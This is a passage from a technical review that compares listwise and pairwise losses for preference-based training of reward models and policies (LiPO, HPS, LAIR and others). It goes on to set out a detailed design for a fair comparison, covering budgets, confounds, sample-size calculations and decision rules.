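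The researchers first varied the length of the TL;DR lists. Under the all-pairs loss, policies did better with longer lists than with two responses per prompt. The loss was the same, so the gain came from the data. But a list of eight also gives the policy four times as many responses to learn from, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same number of responses in separate pairs would have worked as well. The reward model that ranked the responses had been trained on pairs (93,000 for TL;DR), so longer lists passed on more of what it had learned but added no new human judgments.

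The next comparison keeps the lists fixed and changes the loss. The table shows how often PaLM 2, a Google language model, preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer. The last column is for LiPO-λ, the researchers' own loss.

| Task and policy size | All-pairs | Plackett-Luce | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 770 million | 67.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| HH, 770 million | 44.8% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
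| TL;DR, 11 billion | 82.4% | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| HH, 11 billion | 68.8% | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| OpenAssistant, 770 million | 25.5% | 23.5% | 27.1% |

Plackett-Luce never did noticeably better than all-pairs. The 95% confidence intervals in the first four rows are about one point either way. That is the width expected from the choice of test prompts alone, so the intervals leave out differences between training runs.

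Plackett-Luce extracts about 13% more information than all-pairs from lists of eight, according to the earlier count. That count assumes that labellers' choices vary at random, as the Plackett-Luce model describes. A fixed reward model always ranks the same eight responses in the same order, so there is no random error for a more efficient loss to average out.

Only the OpenAssistant test used lists ranked by people. Each list had three responses, with about 2,600 prompts for training and 155 for testing. Plackett-Luce's deficit of 1.9 points amounts to three test prompts and could easily be due to chance.

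### What LiPO's weights add

LiPO-λ did best in every row, but it is a weighted version of the all-pairs loss. It multiplies the loss on each pair by

weight(i, j) = |2^ψ_i − 2^ψ_j| × |1/log(1 + rank_i) − 1/log(1 + rank_j)|

Here ψ is a response's average win probability, and the response's rank is its current position when the list is sorted by the policy's scores. The weights therefore change during training.

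The first factor gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in quality. Liu and colleagues compare a list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 to one with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The Plackett-Luce and all-pairs losses treat these lists identically. LiPO-λ gives the pair of top two responses 58 times as much weight in the first list as in the second, if the ranks are the same. The second factor concentrates training on the top of the list. With eight responses and equal gaps in quality, the pair ranked first and second gets 21 times as much weight as the pair ranked seventh and eighth.

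The gain of 1.0 to 3.1 points over the ordinary all-pairs loss on the first two tasks thus comes partly from information that the other losses discard. This gain resembles the 1.2-point gain from weighting pairs by preference strength in HelpSteer2-Preference. Fixing either factor at a constant value worked worse than using both, so the emphasis on the top of the list seems to matter too, but none of these results favours the Plackett-Luce model.

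Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ, though by a smaller margin with the larger policies. They chose its summary as the best of three 40% of the time with the 770-million-parameter policies, compared with 19% for all-pairs and 16% for Plackett-Luce. With the 11-billion-parameter policies, the figures were 27%, 25% and 19%.

The study compares the losses at a single β, not at equal KL divergence, and some losses move the policy further than others. The softmax loss trained the policy to match each response's share of the list's total win probability. In a list of eight, these probabilities add up to 4, so a response that beats all the others has a target share of only about 23%. Once the policy reaches the targets, training stops widening the gaps between responses, whereas the all-pairs and Plackett-Luce losses keep falling as those gaps grow. The policy trained with the softmax loss won only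 58.6% of comparisons on TL;DR and 28.9% on HH, but a smaller β might have brought its results closer to those of the other losses.

### Later comparisons on text

In *HPS*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the Plackett-Luce loss with training on a single pair per prompt, the best and worst responses. They generated 100 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using five formulas for the policy's implied reward, including DPO's. A second reward model judged the results. Averaged over the five formulas, Plackett-Luce scored 0.430 and the single pair 0.431 on HH, up from 0.425 before training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the scores were 0.409 and 0.417 respectively, up from 0.406.

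Using more of each list therefore brought no gain, even though training took 168 hours instead of 63. The single pair was a strong baseline, though, since Sun and colleagues had found that best-and-worst pairs train good reward models. Training with Plackett-Luce can also be made less demanding. Li and colleagues estimated the gradient, which halved the memory needed to train their mixture of Plackett-Luce models without reducing ranking accuracy.

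The researchers' own method, Hard Preference Sampling (HPS), pairs the best response with one other from the list. Late in training, it mostly picks opponents that score almost as well as the best response. With one opponent, their loss simplifies to

L(HPS) = −log σ(t_1 − t_j − log(K − 1))

The HPS loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a fixed margin, so any advantage comes from the margin and the choice of rejected response, not from modelling the full ranking. Zou and colleagues emphasise that HPS produces much larger gaps between the implied rewards of preferred and rejected responses. The margin should widen those gaps whether or not the answers improve.

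Other evaluations of HPS gave conflicting results. When HPS used DPO's formula, a Qwen 2.5 judge preferred its answers on HH 58.7% of the time and the pairwise policy's answers 13.6% of the time; the rest were ties. The second reward model scored the two policies almost equally, at 0.430 and 0.431. In a study with 20 human raters and 30 prompts, HPS averaged 3.93 out of 5, the single pair 3.82 and Plackett-Luce 3.69.

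Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, also found losses that did better than Plackett-Luce on ranked lists. They trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on lists of five responses ranked by a reward model. One of their two best losses passes each implied reward through the logistic function and sums the results with fixed weights. For a list of five, the weights are 0.40, 0.26, 0.07, −0.19 and −0.54 from best to worst. Training raises the probability of the first three responses and lowers that of the last two, without comparing any two scores directly. They kept only lists in which neighbouring responses had clearly different scores, which removed many of the close comparisons that make human rankings unreliable.

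*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) reports larger gains. Its listwise loss beat ordinary DPO by 2.5, 3.1 and 4.8 points on three models, averaged over six benchmarks. But the method also combines preferences on several criteria, and the DPO baseline learned from only two responses at a time, so the comparison changes the data as well as the loss.

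### Ranked images

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, need a different stand-in for the reward because the exact probability of an image is too hard to compute. Researchers instead measure how much better the trained model removes noise from the image than the starting model does.

*Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) applies the Plackett-Luce loss to this measure and reports consistently better images than pairwise DPO baselines. The comparison would show a benefit of the loss only if the baselines trained on all the pairs from the same lists. RankDPO, an earlier method from *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), uses a weighted all-pairs loss much like LiPO-λ's.

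Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, tested which information in a list matters most. Their method, LAIR, turns reward-model scores into a weight for each image, positive for the better ones and negative for the worse ones. The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ranks, or kept only the identity of the best image. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each version and measured image quality with ImageReward, a reward model that had no part in training:

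| Training | ImageReward score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.165 |
| RankDPO, in the researchers' own implementation | 0.398 |
| LAIR, ranks only | 0.579 |
| LAIR, best image only | 0.780 |
| LAIR, full scores | 0.811 |

LAIR worked better when trained on only the best image than on the full order. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' joint scorers did slightly better with top-choice than with Plackett-Luce. But the two versions of LAIR may also have moved the model by different amounts, because an image's weight determines how far training shifts its implied reward. With five images and a temperature of 1, for example, the best image's weight is 0.11 when training uses ranks and 0.20 when it uses only the winner. A fair test would adjust the weights so that both versions moved the model equally far.

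### From direct training back to RLHF

None of the studies discussed here repeated the full LiPO comparison. LiPO-λ's largest lead over all-pairs, 3.1 points, was on HH, where small differences may not be reproducible. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, couldn't reproduce DPO baselines on HH with the official code. With another implementation, DPO didn't beat the model it started from, and results varied widely between runs.

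Even a reliable difference between losses in DPO might not carry over to reward models. Reward models ranked most of the lists in these studies, so the results don't show how well the losses work with tired labellers, ties or carelessly ordered lower ranks.

DPO computes its scores from the policy's probabilities. With LiPO's β of 0.05, a one-point gap in score between two responses requires their relative probability to change by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. A separate reward model can learn the same gap without changing the policy. DPO can also widen the gap while making both responses less likely, which shifts probability to responses that nobody ranked.

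Another difference is that these studies trained offline, on responses collected beforehand. A loss that makes a reward model more prone to overoptimisation might look no worse in such training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest sampling the lists from the policy as it trains. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) does this, but uses automatic checks of each response instead of human rankings.

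Çağatan and Akgün's main experiment shows that a method's success offline may not predict how it behaves online. They studied SimPO, a relative of DPO that works well offline without comparing the policy to its starting model. They derived a matching objective for reinforcement learning, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, and used it to train summarisation models. At 2.8 billion parameters, every run overoptimised and ended up worse than the starting model. Training with a KL penalty remained stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher. They ran only one seed per setting, and they varied the penalty, not how the model learns from lists. Still, two listwise losses that perform equally well offline could likewise produce reward models that differ in how easily a policy can exploit them.

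## How to design a comparison that would answer the question

To answer the question for language models, a study would train several reward models, or "arms", choose them so that some pairs of arms differ in only one respect, and then train policies against each. Five arms cover the three meanings of "listwise":

| Arm | Labels | Loss | How the reward model reads responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One pair per prompt | Bradley-Terry | Separately |
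| B | Ranked lists | All-pairs | Separately |
| C | The same lists as B | Plackett-Luce | Separately |
| D | The same lists as B | Top-choice | Separately |
| E | The same lists as B | That of B, C or D | Together |

Comparing B with A measures the effect of the data. Both arms use the same loss, because the all-pairs loss on two responses is the Bradley-Terry loss. Comparing C with B measures the effect of the loss, since the lists are identical. Comparing D with B measures how much the order below first place helps, or how much it hurts if labellers are careless about it. Comparing E with the separate scorer that uses the same loss measures the effect of the architecture. Every arm needs the same base model. Because a joint scorer's scores depend on the group, both policies in the architecture comparison should train with GRPO on groups of the same size.

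Taking arm A's pairs from B's rankings would be cheaper, but labellers would have made those judgments with two other responses on the screen. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) argues that a fair comparison needs labels collected in the format that the model trains on. In that paper, Bradley-Terry models trained on preferences converted from ratings of single responses were disappointing.

### Four ways to match the budgets

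"The same amount of data" can mean at least four things, and the choice can decide which arm wins. Suppose the list arms have 10,000 prompts, each with a ranking of four responses. By the earlier count, these rankings give the all-pairs loss as much information as 36,000 separate pairs would. The table shows how many pairs, each on its own prompt, arm A gets under each budget, using the earlier estimates of 180 seconds for a pair and 440 or 740 seconds for a ranking.

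| Equal budget | Prompts in arm A | More than the list arms | Information in B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller time, if labellers remember the responses | 24,400 | 14,400 | 1.5 |
| Labeller time, if they reread for every comparison | 41,100 | 31,100 | 0.9 |
| Judgments, counting a ranking as one | 10,000 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Judgments, counting every implied pair | 60,000 | 50,000 | 0.6 |
| Responses generated | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1.8 |
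| Training compute | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1.8 |

Counting each ranking as one judgment gives listwise labelling a large advantage, while counting the pairs each ranking implies gives pairwise labelling an advantage. For human data, the budget should be labeller time, because that is what developers pay for. When a language model supplies the labels, the budget should be the cost of running it.

Researchers can't set the time budget until they know how long each kind of task takes, so they need a pilot in which the same people do both listwise and pairwise tasks. If times in both formats vary proportionally as much as the HREF annotators' times did, about 300 tasks in each format would be enough to estimate the ratio of the two times to within 7%.

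Matching compute also means matching the number of updates. With 256 responses in each batch, 10,000 lists and 20,000 pairs both take 156 updates per pass. With 64 prompts in each batch, the lists still take 156 but the pairs take 312.

### Confounds in the data

**Prompt diversity.** Under most of these budgets, arm A sees more prompts than the list arms. It may do better on new prompts because its training covered more topics, which would hide a benefit of ranking. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If every response uses the same amount of a fixed budget, the paper's error bound is lower when the budget goes to new prompts instead of extra responses to old ones. If processing a new prompt also uses a lot of the budget, the best number of responses per prompt grows with the 2/3 power of the ratio of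 budget used per prompt to budget used per response, so an eightfold increase in the ratio justifies four times as many responses. The bound applies to responses sampled for training a policy, so it only suggests what might hold for labelled data.

A second version of arm A, called A2, can separate the two effects. It uses B's prompts and responses, but divides each set of four into two pairs and shows labellers each pair on its own. Comparing B with A2 measures the value of ranking the four responses together. Under the equal-response budget, A and A2 both have 20,000 pairs, so if A does better than A2 on new prompts, prompt diversity is the likely cause.

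Lists that mix responses from strong and weak models contain larger differences in quality than pairs from a single model, and labellers judge large differences more accurately. Sun and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for a simulated labeller and normally distributed quality. In one example, a tenfold increase in the variance of quality raised the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 84.3%. A comparison can control for this by drawing every arm's responses at random from the same pool. If some arms have larger average quality gaps, or labellers agree more often on pairs from those arms, the response sources probably differ.

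Methods that select which responses to label complicate the comparison further. The selection methods proposed in *Reviving The Classics* (2025) worked better when labels arrived in small batches, so a study that uses such a method would have to keep the batch size the same in every arm. Random selection avoids this problem.

One arm of a comparison can keep near-ties as noisy labels while another discards them. Katkuri and colleagues required the vision-language model to give complete rankings, but their prompt for RL-VLM-F let it answer that it was unsure, and the code then discarded the pair. Wang and colleagues made annotators choose, but later removed the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero.

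A fair comparison gives annotators the same tie option in both formats. For a tied list, the researcher can average the loss over every order the tie allows. With two responses, this counts as half a win for each, so the same rule works for all the arms. If a gap between arms shrinks when the researcher removes close calls from both formats, ties are a likely cause of the gap.

### Confounds in training

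**Correlated pairs.** Shuffling the pairs from a ranking made InstructGPT's reward model overfit, and it can also contaminate the validation data. If a researcher breaks rankings of four into pairs and sets aside a random 20% of the pairs for validation, 99.97% of those will have another pair from the same ranking in the training data, so the model will look better in validation than it is. Keeping each prompt's responses in one batch prevents the overfitting, and splitting the data by prompt prevents the contamination. Validation accuracy much higher than accuracy on new prompts from the same source is a warning sign.

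**Loss normalisation.** A change of loss can also act as a change of learning rate. At the start of training, when four responses have equal scores, the gradient with respect to those scores has these lengths:

| Loss on a list of four | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|
| All-pairs, summed | 2.24 |
| All-pairs, averaged over six pairs | 0.37 |
| Plackett-Luce | 1.38 |
| Top-choice | 0.87 |

Under plain gradient descent, switching from the averaged all-pairs loss to Plackett-Luce would make the first step 3.7 times as large. The Adam optimiser cancels this constant factor, but gradient clipping and lists of different lengths can bring back part of the difference. The comparison should therefore tune the learning rate separately for each loss. Among Wang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry models trained from scratch, the plain loss worked best at 0.000003 and the other two losses at 0.000002.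 Katkuri and colleagues used a single reward-model learning rate for every loss, which could have favoured one of them. If the better loss changes with the learning rate, the study has mostly measured the effect of tuning.

**Unequal tuning.** If one arm gets more tuning runs than the other, its best score will tend to be higher by chance. When the scores of equally good runs have a standard deviation of half a point, the best of four will average about 0.5 points above their true level, and the best of twelve about 0.8. The extra runs therefore add about 0.3 points by chance, as much as the Plackett-Luce loss might add with lists of four. Each arm should have the same number of runs over an equally wide range of settings, and researchers should choose each arm's best run on validation data and report its score on a separate test set. An arm whose best setting lies at the edge of its range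 probably needs more tuning. Yang and colleagues' separate scorer should also be run with the joint scorer's settings.

**Reward scale.** Wider gaps between scores move a PPO policy further from the starting model at the same KL coefficient. Scores can vary widely: Wang and colleagues' best model scored RewardBench responses from −33.5 to 2.7. To correct for differences in scale, the researcher can sample several responses per prompt from the starting model, measure how much each reward model's scores vary within a prompt, and rescale all the reward models to the same spread. Training with several KL coefficients also helps, because scale is the likely explanation if two policies differ at the same coefficient but have the same quality at the same KL divergence.

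### Confounds in the evaluation

Labelling instructions can lead a reward model to favour a certain response length. Wang and colleagues told annotators to prefer the shorter response when two were otherwise equal. If ranking four responses produces more close calls than judging pairs, the same instruction will affect the listwise arms of the comparison more. Length can also change during policy training. Their Llama policy's answers averaged about 1,730 characters before training with REINFORCE and 2,200 after.

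All arms should have the same instructions, and the study should report response lengths and both ordinary and length-adjusted win rates. If one arm's policies write longer answers at the same KL divergence and their lead shrinks after the adjustment, there is reason to suspect that length explains part of the lead.

**A judge with the labeller's biases.** Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their best reward model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on RewardBench's hard chat questions. The two models were within 2.2 points on the subsets with human labels, but Skywork's led by 11 to 19 points on those with GPT-4's labels, possibly because its training data included GPT-4's judgments.

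A loss that extracts more information from the labels also fits the labeller's quirks more closely, and a judge with the same quirks will score it higher for that, even if every arm uses the same labeller. The final judges should therefore be people who did not label the training data, or at least a model from a different family than the labeller. A lead that appears only when the labeller's own model is the judge shouldn't count.

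### What to measure

Held-out accuracy is the easiest outcome to measure. The comparison should use the same test sets for every arm and include both separate pairs and rankings, since a test in one format may favour the arm trained on that format. A second set of tests should use prompts and response models that were absent from training.

Test sets don't necessarily need long lists. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated labelling effort as the number of comparisons needed to sort each list. For the same number of comparisons, accuracy predicted policy quality under best-of-N sampling better when each prompt had more responses, though the benefit soon levelled off. Under PPO there was no clear benefit.

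The main outcome should be policy quality plotted against KL divergence. In a simulation, quality is the true reward. With human judges, it is the share of comparisons the policy wins when the judge sees two answers in random order and doesn't know which arm produced them. Researchers should save the policy at the same KL values in every run and continue training past the point where quality peaks, because differences in overoptimisation may be small before then.

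Each arm also needs several reward models and several policies, trained with different random seeds. Suppose that reward-model training makes policy quality vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and policy training adds another 3. With enough computing for 12 policies per arm, the researcher could divide the runs in several ways:

| Reward models | Policies for each | Standard error of the arm's average |
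|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.0 |

Twelve policies trained against the same reward model say little about the loss, because that reward model may have been unusually good or bad.

### How many judgments and runs

Both calculations use a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, so the study would detect a real difference of the stated size four times out of five.

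For the first, suppose that one arm's policy really wins 52% of comparisons against another's. The number of independent judgments needed to distinguish this from 50% is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

Several judgments of the same pair of answers are not independent. With ten judgments per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number of judgments needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 4,900 to about 13,700. Using 4,900 different prompts with one judgment each is more efficient.

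Even then, the result applies only to the two policies tested. If the true win rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across pairs of policies, a study with 500 judgments per pair would need about 30 pairs, or 15,000 judgments in total, to detect the same difference between the arms.

The second calculation uses the spread between runs in Katkuri and colleagues' button-pressing task with lists of four. The standard errors over five seeds were 18.4 points for Plackett-Luce and 8.2 for all-pairs. Multiplying by √5 gives standard deviations of 41.1 and 18.3. To detect a difference of ten points in the success rate, each arm needs

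n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (41.1² + 18.3²) / 10² ≈ 160 seeds

Matching the seeds across arms helps only a little. The five differences between matched runs were −25, 50, −60, −10 and 25 points, with a standard deviation of 42.9, which lowers the requirement to about 145 seeds per arm. More test attempts per policy wouldn't help much either, because the noise from using 20 attempts accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. Five differences give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the differences are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the number of matched seeds runs from about 50 to 1,200.

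Differences in held-out accuracy are easier to detect, but the choice of loss is expected to have a very small effect. If two reward models disagree on 5% of the test pairs, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes about 3,900 test pairs, and detecting a 0.3-point difference takes about 44,000. A study of the loss should therefore include longer lists, such as nine responses, where the predicted gain is about twice as large.

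### A cheap version and a confirmatory one

The cheap version replaces the labellers with an existing reward model and treats its score as the true reward, as Sun and colleagues did. The error rates (5% to 38%) and label budgets (5,000 to 40,000) in their study are a good starting point. Smaller budgets are risky. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) reports noisy results with fewer than 5,000 annotations, with performance sometimes falling as the budget grew.

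One simulated labeller can label the data for every arm of the comparison. It adds random noise to the true reward of each response and sorts the responses by the total. If the noise is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, the sorted pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and longer lists follow the Plackett-Luce model. The researchers can then make the labeller less ideal, for example by ordering the lower ranks at random, favouring the first response on the list or breaking ties by length.

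Five arms (A, A2, B, C and D), three error rates, two budgets and 20 seeds would require 600 reward models. The researchers could test them all with best-of-N sampling, which takes little compute, and then limit reinforcement learning to one error rate and one budget, which would require 100 policies. With 20 matched seeds, they could detect a difference of about two thirds of the standard deviation between matched runs. They could test the joint scorers of arm E once they know which separate scorer is best.

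A simulation can save the cost of a human study. If B does no better than A2 even with a careful simulated labeller, there is little reason to pay people for rankings. However, a simulation can't show how long people take to rank four responses or how careful they are.

The confirmatory version would focus on comparing A and B, with equal labeller time for each. Each labeller should alternate between the two formats from session to session, so that differences in skill don't favour one arm. Some pairs should appear both alone and inside a list, to measure any drop in care when labellers judge lists.

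At 440 seconds each, 10,000 rankings take about 1,220 hours, and arm A gets the same number of hours. The final 15,000 judgments add 750 hours if each takes three minutes. The total is roughly 3,200 hours, or about $100,000 at the $31 an hour that the experts in Hwang and colleagues' study earned. Arms C, D and E reuse B's lists, so each further comparison would add 750 hours of judging, plus the computing.

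### How to read the results

Before collecting any data, the researchers should choose the KL divergence for the main comparison and the smallest difference that would matter to a developer. If that is a win rate of 52%, the following rule applies to B against A, and likewise to any other contrast:

- **No practical difference:** the 90% confidence interval for B's win rate lies entirely between 48% and 52%.
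- **For B:** the first condition fails, and the 95% interval lies entirely above 50%.
- **Against B:** the first condition fails, and the 95% interval lies entirely below 50%.
- **Undecided:** anything else.

The first condition is checked first because a very large study could find that B wins 50.5% of the time, a real difference but too small to matter. Showing that two arms are equivalent takes slightly more data than finding a difference, about 5,400 independent judgments if the true win rate is 50%. A result that is merely not significant, like most of those in the robot experiment, belongs in the last category.

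Testing many contrasts would make a false positive more likely, so the study should name B against A and C against B as its main tests. Using a 2.5% threshold for each raises the number of judgments needed per contrast from 4,900 to about 5,900.

Some combinations of results would call for a more specific conclusion:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| B beats A for the same number of judgments, but not for the same labeller time | Rankings contain more information, but not enough to pay for the extra time |
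| B beats A2 but not A | Ranking helps, but a developer would gain at least as much from new prompts |
| B beats A in held-out accuracy, but their policies are equally good | Rankings improve the reward model without improving the product |
| C beats B on people's rankings, but not on simulated Plackett-Luce rankings | Plackett-Luce copes better with the way people depart from the model |
| C beats B at a low KL divergence and loses at a high one | The better loss depends on how far the developer intends to train |
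| E beats its separate twin on lists, but not when both train and score only pairs | Joint scoring helps only when there are more than two responses to compare |
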